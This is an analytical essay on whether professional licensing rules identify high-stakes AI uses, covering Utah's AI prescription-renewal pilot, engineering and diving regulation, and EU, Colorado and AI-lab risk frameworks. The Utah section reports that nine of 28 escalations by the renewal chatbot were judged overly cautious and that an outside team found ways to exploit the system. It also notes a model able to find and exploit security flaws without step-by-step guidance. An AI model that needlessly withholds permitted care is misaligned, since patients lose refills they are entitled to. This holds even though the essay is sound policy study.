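Utah has gone furthest in letting software perform a reserved act, in this case renewing prescriptions. Its AI office can suspend particular state rules while a company tests a product, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The office signed an agreement with the start-up Doctronic in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Under the arrangement described in the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company if the company kept to a contract with safety and privacy protections.

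The patient pays $4 and answers questions about their medicines and medical history. The chatbot confirms in a national pharmacy database that a valid prescription exists. It can then send a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a local pharmacy, or pass the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug or change a treatment plan.

About 190 drugs are eligible, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and high cholesterol, as well as psychiatric drugs and birth control. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which should rule out warfarin. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, considers most of these drugs low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She is more worried that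 one approval will quickly lead to much broader uses.

The plan was to withdraw doctors in three phases:

1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. Doctors review renewals soon after the AI has issued them.
3. Doctors check only a random sample.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a health care and AI newsletter article, says the first phase covers 250 requests in each group of medicines and the second covers the next 1,000. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10 percent of cases, which would be much weaker. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, so "autonomous" was a more accurate description of what was planned than of how the pilot was operating.

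Utah had little evidence about AI prescription renewals when it began allowing them. In the Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) notes that the only publication on Doctronic's technology was a paper by the company's own scientists. They compared its diagnoses with those of human doctors in 500 telehealth consultations and found that 80 percent matched. The paper didn't show whether the system could safely renew prescriptions, which is a different task from diagnosis, though both are reserved for licence holders. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

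### The medical board objects

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. They wrote that overseeing refills is "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires rechecking the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works.

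The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), the directors of the state's AI office and licensing division replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory.

The board partly relied on the reasoning behind the licence map, that the task must be dangerous because the law reserves it. That reasoning is weak on its own, since the same state lets pharmacists refill many of the same medicines in an emergency without asking a doctor. The board's argument about reassessment is better. Its chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that when he sees people after six months, their medical situation has often changed. He also noted that the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

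The AI office addressed these concerns in its memorandum of 6 May. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the rest of its class. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it wanted the chatbot to ask about bruising, blood in the urine, planned surgery and any new use of aspirin or drugs like ibuprofen. Patients who answered "yes" to any question would be referred to a doctor. Patients on these drugs would also need up-to-date laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that. Those taking chlorthalidone, a common blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

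These proposals are hard to reconcile with the state's reassurance that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. They are also far more useful to a test designer than the board's legal point. Every drug on the list requires a prescription, so the reserved act is the same for flecainide as for a cholesterol tablet. Identifying which renewals could kill someone took people who knew the drugs. The members of the medical and pharmacy boards who raised these concerns were therefore valuable as experts, even though the state gave them no power to stop the pilot.

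The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also had to decide whether the chatbot needed the patient's full medical record. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether they have failing kidneys or were recently in hospital. The office recommended, but did not require, that patients share their records or book a free telehealth appointment. One reason it gave was that pharmacists already make emergency refills without the full record. But it conceded that the comparison was incomplete, because a pharmacist can talk to the customer face to face and may remember them. A licence holder's permission to do something can depend on information that software doesn't have.

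### What the Utah data can show

Fierce Healthcare reported Doctronic's results for the first five months. Of every 100 requests, on average, the AI recommended renewing 72 and escalated 28 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with about 65 or 66 of the 72 recommendations and asked for more information on the rest. A second doctor reviewed those and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary, which left about two renewals that neither doctor would have approved on the information the AI had gathered. Doctors thought about 19 of the 28 escalations were right and nine were overly cautious.

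Doctronic prefers to quote the 97 percent of recommended renewals that at least one of the two doctors approved. That measure is generous, because the second doctor could approve a renewal that the first had not. The first doctor's 91 percent is a fairer measure of agreement. But doctors don't always agree with one another. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, the AI office said that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

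The company also reports no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. If no harm occurs in *n* cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. For 600 renewals that is 1 in 200, which would be alarming for a service meant to handle routine refills. Even if it found no harm, the planned review of 250 requests in a group of medicines could rule out only rates above about 1 in 83. Doctors were also still approving the renewals, so the lack of reported harm is better evidence about the AI and a doctor together than about the AI alone.

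The data are better evidence about ordinary mistakes. About three months in, the office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that no disagreement between the AI and the doctors had carried more than a minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team had found ways to exploit the system, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. It had hoped that easier renewals would help people keep taking their medicines, and its memorandum cites an estimate that failure to do so is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. An evaluation that counted only bad renewals would miss the harm to a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets.

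### Where the pilot stands

Utah has since started a second pilot, which lets Legion Health's AI renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. The system must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 two more companies, Nolla and August AI, had pilots and two large health systems had signed on. The new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and have outside evaluators, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

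Doctronic's pilot was still running under a sandbox agreement on 1 December 2026. The original agreement was for 12 months from signing, so the state has presumably extended it or counted the year from the launch. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft state law, published on 24 November, that would keep such systems in the sandbox. Under the draft, a licensed provider gives "meaningful review" only by judging the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them. Checking a sample of outputs or checking them afterwards doesn't count. Doctronic's second and third phases would fail that test, so completing its own plan would not be enough for the company to leave the sandbox.

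A state can waive its own licensing rules but not the FDA's authority over medical devices. In *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said that Utah and Doctronic were very likely not complying with federal device law. The FDA has not stepped in. Device law would have been more useful here than licensing law because it addresses whether a product works safely for its intended use.

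### How well reserved acts predict harmful errors

None of these studies directly compared error rates on reserved and unreserved tasks. Someone could do this quite cheaply with existing material. For instance, lawyers could mark whether the best reply to each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations would involve a reserved act, and doctors could rate how much harm each model's reply might do. If most of the severe errors occurred in the reserved conversations, the case for using practice acts to choose test tasks would be much stronger.

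The evidence so far suggests that scope-of-practice rules would identify many of the severe errors but miss a large share. A list of reserved acts would lead an evaluator to test for wrong diagnoses and unsafe doses, but not for emergencies in which ChatGPT Health's advice was to wait until the next day, or for the omitted medical tests in the NOHARM study. The list also would not distinguish flecainide from a cholesterol tablet. These gaps matter more for a chatbot than for an unlicensed person, because many more people will ask a chatbot than an unlicensed stranger whether their chest pain can wait.

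The Utah pilot suggests that a whole reserved act, such as prescribing, is too broad a unit for deciding what to restrict. A ban on all AI prescribing would have stopped renewals of low-risk drugs, which doctors nearly always approved, but permitting all of it would have allowed AI to prescribe flecainide. The state ended up with a list of drugs, questions to ask about each of the riskier ones, and the answers that require referral to a doctor, most of which a pharmacist could have drafted without consulting the practice act.

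## What do engineering and diving instruction show?

Licensing is a much poorer guide to danger in engineering and diving instruction than in medicine, where most dangerous work belongs to some licensed profession. Most American engineers have no licence, including many who design cars and aircraft, yet Oregon once fined an unlicensed man for emailing people a formula for traffic lights. A careless diving instructor can get a student killed, but in most countries private agencies certify instructors and the state issues no licence.

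### The seal and responsible charge

In the United States, state boards license professional engineers after checking their education, experience and exam results. The boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose *Model Law* (2023) is a template practice act for states to adopt. It reserves for licensed engineers work that requires engineering training and could affect public health, safety or welfare. It lists products and machines as well as buildings, so it covers both car brakes and bridges.

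Engineers stamp finished plans with a personal seal that identifies who is responsible for the design. They may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", which the template defines as "direct control and personal supervision". Unlicensed staff may help with drawings and calculations, but a licence holder must verify their work and make the final decisions.

The template's definition doesn't rank structures by danger, so a stadium roof and a small retaining wall both count as engineering. According to NCEES meeting minutes (2026), a task force is drafting a definition of "significant structures" to add to the template. The new definition could be much more useful for choosing test tasks, since it would presumably separate buildings whose collapse could kill many people from the rest.

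### Why most engineers need no licence

Manufacturers can usually employ unlicensed engineers under a rule called the industrial exemption. Largely because of this rule, the great majority of practising American engineers have no licence, according to the trade magazine Design World. States word the exemption differently. Oregon's version covers engineering that is incidental to someone's own operations, provided they don't offer it directly to the public.

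So an engineer can design brakes for a carmaker without a licence, but would probably need one to design the drainage for the factory car park as an outside consultant. The exemption also covers people who design aircraft and medical devices. This makes some sense because a carmaker can judge its own engineers, whereas a family who hires someone to look at a cracked wall usually can't judge that person's work. Regulators also check many of the products. An aircraft design, for example, needs federal approval before an airline can fly it.

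Engineering societies disagree about the exemption. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licence holders, wants states to abolish it. NSPE counts licensing exemptions of some kind in 53 states and territories. Its position statement, *Licensure Exemptions*, argues that someone in the chain of decisions should have an overriding duty to safety. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, supported the exemption, partly because licences don't transfer easily between states, and offered to reconsider if the licensing boards fixed that. That objection is about paperwork and gives an evaluator no reason to treat exempt work as safe.

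The industrial exemption is easy to avoid when choosing evaluations, because an evaluator can use the definition of engineering and ignore the list of people who don't need a licence. The NCEES template has no industrial exemption anyway. Restrictions are harder to fix, because a rule that follows licensing law also adopts its exemptions, and so could require a licensed engineer to review AI work on the car park but not on the cars.

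### Software engineers didn't want one

Software now controls brakes, pacemakers and aircraft, but American attempts to license the people who write it have mostly failed. Hadley (2022) recounts this history in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*. Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, opposed licensing as premature and unlikely to solve the problems with software quality and reliability. NCEES introduced a licensing exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

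Hadley suggests that limited interest outside Texas, wide exemptions inside it and weak enforcement all contributed. None of these reflects how much damage bad software can do. Even the association, in its objection, accepted that the quality problems existed. An evaluator who followed licensing law would have had a reason to test safety-critical code in Texas but almost nowhere else.

### A $500 fine for traffic-light mathematics

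Engineering law can also cover work that hardly anyone would call dangerous. Mats Järlström, who has a Swedish engineering degree and runs an audio testing business in Oregon, began studying traffic lights after his wife got a $150 fine at a camera-monitored junction. He concluded that the light's timing was unfair, according to NSPE's *Oregon Case Highlights Free Speech, Engineering Practice* (2018). He thought the standard formula for the length of a yellow light didn't properly account for drivers who slow down as they approach, for instance to turn.

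The state's engineering board, OSBEELS, described Järlström's offences in its *Final Order by Default* (2017). He had sent his calculations to NCEES, *60 Minutes*, a local television station, the county sheriff and a creator of a well-known traffic signal formula. The board decided that he had practised engineering without a licence by critiquing and altering the standard formula and then submitting the result to members of the public. It also objected to his calling himself an engineer, and fined him $500.

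Oregon's definition made this easy because it covered "any professional service or creative work requiring engineering education, training and experience". It also covered using special knowledge of mathematics or physics to evaluate or design public works. Järlström claimed the exemption for work incidental to his own operations. The board refused because traffic lights have nothing to do with audio equipment and because it considered his emails an offer of work directly to the public. If a manufacturer of traffic signals had employed him to do the same calculation, the exemption might well have covered him.

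Järlström sued on free-speech grounds. In December 2018 a federal court issued a permanent injunction that lets him discuss his theories and call himself an engineer (Wilson, *Oregon Engineer Wins Traffic-Light Timing Lawsuit*, Institute for Justice, 2019). The board withdrew its order. But the court did not find any part of the practice act unconstitutional, according to OSBEELS's *Judge Issues Opinion and Order in U.S. District Court for Oregon* (2019), so the broad definition of engineering work survived.

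A yellow light that is too short can cause a crash, so the subject is serious. But Järlström could only try to persuade the people who controlled the signals, and they had engineers to check his mathematics. Read literally, Oregon's definition would treat a chatbot that checks a student's traffic-light calculations much like one that sets a city's signals. Including both in an evaluation would add little burden, but restricting both would be unwarranted in the student's case.

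### Who may seal a design that AI drafted?

Engineering boards and societies generally allow engineers to use AI, but want much more than a final check. North Carolina's engineering board lets them use it even to produce a final product, according to its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). The engineer must keep responsible charge throughout, verify the input data, record inputs and outputs, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Engineers also should not use AI to take on projects outside their existing competence.

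NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies a similar standard to the case of an experienced engineer who used unfamiliar AI drafting software to design changes to groundwater infrastructure and gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required. NSPE's ethics board concluded that using the software was acceptable but that failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing the plans was unethical. It found no general duty to tell the client about the AI, though it encouraged engineers to consider doing so.

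Under NSPE's definition, reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them doesn't amount to responsible charge. An engineer therefore couldn't stamp plans for an extension that a homeowner had generated with a chatbot, however carefully the engineer checked them. Anthropic's "qualified person", who need only review a recommendation before it reaches the customer, might not meet this standard either. An engineer who has followed a design from the start probably knows better which assumptions to question. Neither the North Carolina board nor NSPE cites evidence that involvement from the start catches more errors than a thorough review at the end. Still, the groundwater case shows that a seal provides little assurance when the licence holder barely reviews the work.

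### How safe are AI's designs?

Models still break safety limits on many difficult design tasks. The most detailed evidence comes from *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on 85 realistic engineering tasks. Each task came with a project folder of about 60 files, some out of date or irrelevant. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest mean score, 50.6 percent. It scored 46.6 percent on the ten structural tasks, which include designing a roof deck to carry drifting snow.

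Those scores are a poor measure of safety. Han and colleagues scored most of the tasks that engineers had built together with AI agents, including the structural ones, by this formula:

s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

Here p is the share of all requirements that the design meets. G is 1 if the design meets every "hard" requirement (those on safety and feasibility) and 0 otherwise. O′ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a design is cheaper or otherwise better than a naive one. A design that meets 91 percent of the requirements but breaks a safety limit scores 0.4 × 0.91, or about 36 percent, while one that meets every requirement but is no cheaper than the naive design scores 40 percent. This gap of about four percentage points greatly understates the difference in safety.

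Opus 5.5's designs on these tasks met 91 percent of their requirements on average, but only 41.3 percent of the designs met every hard requirement. Some of the failed designs were presumably infeasible rather than dangerous, and a builder would notice many of those. Han and colleagues also redesigned these tasks until an earlier model could no longer do them well, so the failure rate on ordinary jobs should be lower. Their main results compare models with each other, not with human engineers.

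Other tests have found similar weaknesses. In *EngiWorld* (2026), seven models made 231 attempts at design optimisation, and 169 scored zero, mostly because the designs failed basic feasibility checks. In some *CivilCADBench* (2026) tasks, a model had to adapt a civil engineering drawing to a new design. Of the values that needed to change, GPT-6 Astra got 48 percent right, left 18 percent unchanged, and got wrong or omitted the other 34 percent. Its pages scored 58.1 on average, while copying the old page would have scored 64.1. A drawing could therefore score well and look professional but still contain dimensions from the wrong project.

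*Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 wrote scripts for structural analysis, it failed every problem in two commercial programs, SAP2000 and ETABS. Often the software couldn't import the file properly, which is frustrating but fairly safe. In a third program, the model wrote valid commands that described the structure wrongly. Those errors are much harder to catch, so a safety evaluation should weigh them far more heavily.

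Software can catch many design errors without a licensed reviewer. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design beams, trusses and frames in 44 cases. Without feedback, the designs complied with the building code 56.8 percent of the time. That rose to 98.6 percent when a physics program analysed each design, reported every violation and sent the design back for repair. Changing the underlying model made no detectable difference.

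The same code checks appear to have supplied both the feedback and the score, so the 98.6 percent is probably too high. A strength check also can't detect that the model designed a beam for the wrong load, so the system asks its user to confirm the loads and supports. Even so, an automatic check may be a better condition than a signature for allowing some AI designs, and rules could certainly require both.

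Licensing has influenced what engineering benchmarks cover. Han and colleagues chose the kinds of work that licensed professionals sign off, such as buildings, roads and power distribution. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) leaves out "stamped design responsibility" because a benchmark can't supply the necessary context and liability. The point about liability is correct, but a benchmark can still check whether a roof would hold.

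On the exempt side, *OWE-Bench* (2026) tests models on designing an aircraft. One of 112 attempts, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the performance ceiling. The ceiling measures performance, so this result doesn't show how many of the other designs were unsafe.

### Who checks diving instructors?

Diving instruction relies mostly on private certification. Agencies such as the Professional Association of Diving Instructors (PADI) train and certify instructors, and most recreational training follows the rules of an industry body, the World Recreational Scuba Training Council (WRSTC). According to *Is Scuba Diving Dangerous?* in Alert Diver, the magazine of the diving safety organisation DAN Europe, these rules limit recreational dives to 40 metres and largely keep divers out of caves and wrecks, so that they can always make an emergency ascent. An international standard, ISO 24802, also covers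 instructor training. Its first part is ISO's *Recreational diving services* (2014).

Some countries add legal rules. France requires anyone paid to teach diving to hold a recognised qualification, and Israel and the Maldives also regulate recreational diving by law. In Great Britain, the Diving at Work Regulations 1997 apply when an instructor or guide is at work. *Recreational divers who are paying for a dive guide or instructor*, from the British safety regulator HSE, says there should be a written plan that covers first aid and oxygen and names a supervisor, a qualified rescue diver and a person on the surface who can summon help.

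The British rules mostly regulate how people run a dive. HSE's *Recreational diving projects* (2014) defines competence as a combination of training, knowledge and experience, much as Anthropic does for its reviewers, and treats qualifications as one way to show it. The regulations apply only when someone is at work, so they don't cover a volunteer at a diving club who takes a novice to the same depth as a paid instructor would, even though the dive is just as dangerous.

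### How deadly is diving?

Estimates of the diving death rate differ more than twentyfold. Lippmann (2026), in *Scuba tank fill survey in Victoria, Australia*, counted tank fills at the state's dive shops and clubs between July 2024 and June 2025. One fill usually means one dive, so he estimated about 50,000 dives. Two divers died, which gives a rate of 4 per 100,000 dives, but one fewer death would have halved that rate. The table compares this estimate with the others that Lippmann lists and a lower one for the United States.

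| Divers | Deaths per 100,000 dives | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 2024–25 | 4 | 0.40–14.45 |
| Victoria, 1993 survey | 2.5 | 0.3–9.03 |
| British Columbia, 2000 | 2.05 | 0.42–6.0 |
| One large Victorian operator, 2007–2014 | 1.64 | 0.20–5.93 |
| One New Zealand operator, 2008–2014 | 1.03 | 0.03–5.70 |
| United States, 2006–2015 | 0.18 | Not given here |

The US estimate is usually quoted as 1.8 deaths per million dives. Chance alone probably doesn't explain why it is so low, because even the lower end of the latest Victorian interval is more than twice as high. The number of dives is hard to estimate, and Lippmann warns that surveys of how often people dive suffer from reporting bias. An overestimate would make diving look safer than it is. Water conditions may also differ between the US and Victoria.

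Supervised beginners have a fairly good safety record. PADI's introductory programme lets people without a certificate dive with a professional. *Mortality rate during professionally guided scuba diving experiences for uncertified divers, 1992–2019* counted 79 deaths among about 7.1 million registrations. The estimated rate fell from 2.55 per 100,000 participants in 1992–2005 to 0.87 in 2006–2019, though some of the fall may be because operators failed to register many early customers. These rates are per participant, so they aren't exactly comparable with the rates per dive, but they suggest that private training and supervision can keep the risk to complete novices low without a state licence.

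Alert Diver also cites the price of insurance as a sign of low risk, since a year's coverage against diving accidents can cost as little as $100. DAN insures divers, so it should know the risk, though it also has an interest in people continuing to dive. But premiums and death rates mostly reflect people who had training or supervision, so an evaluator can't use them to predict what would happen to someone who followed bad advice. A diver who comes up too fast can develop gas bubbles in the body, which in severe cases cause paralysis or death. In May 2026, five Italian divers died in a deep cave in the Maldives, and a military diver died trying to recover their bodies. Ordinary recreational training doesn't come close to preparing divers for caves like that, but a chatbot will presumably get questions about them.

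### Asking a chatbot about a dive

*Can AI make you a better diver, or put you at risk?*, an article in DAN Europe's magazine Alert Diver, warns that using a chatbot to calculate decompression, or for any other diving advice, "can be fatal". Dubravka Vejnović, the technical diver who wrote it, worries that a chatbot asked about diving with a cold might give a balanced answer when the safe answer is no. She also lists errors she has seen on social media, such as claims that body fat is an advantage in diving and that rebreathers, which recycle a diver's breath, eliminate the risk of decompression sickness.

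The warning is sensible, but it is weak evidence about current models because its examples are anecdotes from social media accounts, and the article doesn't name the models or give the prompts. It also cites no systematic evaluation of AI diving advice. Several benchmarks test AI on engineering and large ones test it on medicine, but apparently none measures how often a chatbot would give a diver a dangerous ascent plan. A basic test would take little work to build, because validated dive-planning software could supply the correct answers to many questions.

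Even this warning wouldn't justify restricting the whole subject of diving. Vejnović accepts that chatbots can help people review terminology and summarise research. She is concerned about people who use them instead of training, proper dive planning or medical advice.

### Would private certification repair the map?

Adding privately certified work would catch diving instruction, but it would also add many false alarms. Among the eleven occupations used earlier to measure the map's accuracy, however, both recall and precision improve. If a licence in any state or a private certificate is enough to list an occupation, recall rises from 6/7 to 7/7 because the diving instructor is now included, and precision rises slightly from 6/10 to 7/11, or 64 percent.

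The table makes that result look better than it is because it omits the many harmless occupations that have private certificates but no licence. Adding sommeliers, life coaches, wedding planners, piano tuners and professional organisers would cut precision to 7/16, or 44 percent. Certificates are easy to create because an association can issue one without persuading a legislature that anybody is in danger.

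Private certification also does little to cover the parts of engineering that scope-of-practice rules miss. People who design brakes don't generally need a personal certificate, because the main safeguards are the manufacturer's own tests and rules about the finished product. Programmers, by contrast, can get certificates in dozens of software products, but most of these certificates have no particular connection with safety.

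A scheme's requirements are better evidence of danger than its existence. Diving rules provide for oxygen, a rescue diver and someone on the surface who can call for help, which suggests that the rule-makers thought a customer might die. A wine exam requires none of these. An evaluator could search private standards and workplace codes for emergency provisions and add the activities they cover to the licence map. This would add diving but not sommelier work, though it would still miss dangerous work that nobody has written rules for.

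A certificate is less useful for deciding what to restrict. If a company wanted a person to check its AI's dive plans, certification would help the company find a competent instructor. But certification wouldn't show that the check was necessary, or that an instructor would catch more mistakes than dive-planning software.

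## Which high-stakes AI uses fall outside licensed practice?

Licensing law leaves out at least four kinds of high-stakes AI use: decisions that institutions make about people, physical control of machines, help for people who want to cause mass harm, and everyday dangers that no profession covers. Practice acts mostly protect customers from incompetent practitioners, but in these cases the person at risk usually isn't a professional's customer, or the customer is the one who wants to cause harm.

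Governments, AI companies and researchers have other ways of listing high-stakes uses. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, provides terms for comparing these lists. A legal definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulation (false alarms) and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do (missed domains). He also suggests that rules could target a technical approach, an application (such as facial recognition) or a capability (such as physically acting on the world). The licence map and most of the other lists target applications.

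### Decisions about people

A bank that turns down a loan application isn't providing the applicant with a professional service, and neither is an employer choosing whom to interview, a landlord choosing a tenant, or an agency deciding who gets benefits. Some staff may hold licences, as US mortgage loan originators do, but those licences don't ensure a credit score is accurate.

Errors in these decisions are also hard to spot from a single case. A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the model was wrong, and an expert who reads one file may not be able to either. An evaluator needs the records of many applicants to see whether a model rejects some groups unfairly.

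The EU's AI Act covers many such decisions directly. Its *Annex III* lists eight areas where certain AI systems count as "high-risk": biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The employment entry covers systems that filter job applications or inform promotions and dismissals. The essential services entry includes credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and eligibility for public benefits. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, providers must meet requirements that include quality standards for their test data.

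Annex III of the EU AI Act hardly overlaps with professional practice. Its entry on courts covers AI that helps a judge apply the law, but not AI that advises a defendant. The clearest overlap is the triage of emergency patients. Otherwise, the annex covers access to health care but not the care itself. For example, it lists systems that decide whether a patient qualifies for publicly funded treatment, but not a chatbot that tells a patient to double their warfarin dose, though medical device law might apply to the chatbot.

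The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, so the maker of a hiring tool released before that date could avoid the requirements for as long as it makes no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives non-exhaustive examples for companies unsure whether a system is high-risk.

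### Colorado's consequential decisions

Colorado's law is narrower and starts sooner. In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect. The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

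The act covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision about someone. A decision is consequential if it affects a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services, or the price or pay they are offered in those domains. A tool materially influences the decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The housing domain includes a landlord's choice of tenant, which Annex III doesn't list, though the annex's entry on credit scoring might cover some tenant-screening tools.

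California has similar rules that start on the same day, but according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only where software substantially replaces human decision-making. If software scores rental applicants, but an employee who understands the scores and can overrule them reads each file, California's rules wouldn't apply. Colorado's would if the score affected the outcome. California's rules also exclude insurance, government services, and businesses below certain thresholds for revenue and data use.

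Colorado's act also has large exemptions. Most of it doesn't apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees, or to health-care providers and health plans covered by federal privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. A general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits using its output for them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allow many such uses with human review, so a court that read the exemption literally might decide their chatbots don't qualify.

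The act does not require anyone to test a tool. It dropped the impact assessments that the 2024 law would have required, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Instead, businesses must tell people when they use such a tool. After an adverse decision, they must explain the tool's role and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and must consider the primary evidence rather than simply accept the tool's output, but does not need a licence.

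Developers must tell their customers about a tool's known limitations, but they have no duty to test for them. This slightly discourages testing, because a developer that looks hard for problems will have more to disclose. The state was still writing the detailed rules in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two other campaign groups asked for stronger rules.

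### Software that moves things

Practice acts regulate people who do work for others, so they rarely apply when software moves a robot arm or opens a valve. A few states license crane operators, but the licence is for the person at the controls. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers some of these uses, including safety components in the operation of road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

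For most machines, the AI Act relies on product safety law to determine which AI systems are high-risk. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sets out two conditions. The AI system must be a regulated product, such as a medical device or toy, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product must require an independent body to assess it before sale.

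The AI Act's product rules apply the licence map's idea to things instead of people. They rely on legislatures' earlier decisions about which products need an outside check, so they also have some of the same gaps. For example, they can cover AI inside a product, but not a general chatbot that helps an engineer design one.

The 2026 amendments made the test depend more clearly on what happens when the software fails. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that adjusts a robot's speed to save electricity could still count if an error could make the arm hit someone. Knowing what a failure could do is far more useful to an evaluator than knowing whether the robot's operator needs a licence.

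The same amendments also moved machinery, including industrial robots, to a part of the AI Act where most of its requirements don't apply directly, so any equivalent requirements would have to come through machinery law. For AI in products that remain fully covered, the high-risk requirements start on 2 August 2028.

### Users who want to do harm

Licensing is meant to ensure that practitioners do their work competently, but a competent answer to a request for help with a biological weapon is dangerous. A test for misuse must therefore count some accurate answers as failures, unlike a test of medical advice. Requiring review by a licensed professional wouldn't help much either, because an attacker has no reason to submit the answer for review.

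AI companies identify high-stakes uses mainly by how much damage they could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

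On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which triggers stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The licence map would probably have missed this ability, because cybersecurity work generally doesn't require a licence.

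Severity thresholds are a poor way to find dangerous everyday advice. The harm from a use can be written as

H = n × p × d

where n is the number of times people use the model in that way, p is the chance that a use causes harm, and d is the damage each time it does. The frameworks look for an enormous d. But suppose that, of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week, one in a million is seriously injured by following a bad answer. That would be 230 people a week, or about 12,000 a year. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but it shows how a very small error rate could injure thousands. Bad medical advice still isn't novel, so it would presumably fail OpenAI's five-part test.

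Each company also writes its own framework and can change it. OpenAI has two, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations under laws such as the AI Act, says that the other, the Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently. An evaluator who used these documents as a list would need to check which definition applied.

### Dangers that belong to no profession

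Many dangerous questions come up when people wouldn't think of hiring a professional. Someone tells a companion chatbot that they no longer want to live, a walker asks whether a mushroom is edible, or a householder asks which wire to disconnect. The new therapy laws cover only some conversations like the one with the companion chatbot. Many states license electricians but let householders do at least some of their own wiring, and people generally don't need a licence to pick mushrooms for their own use.

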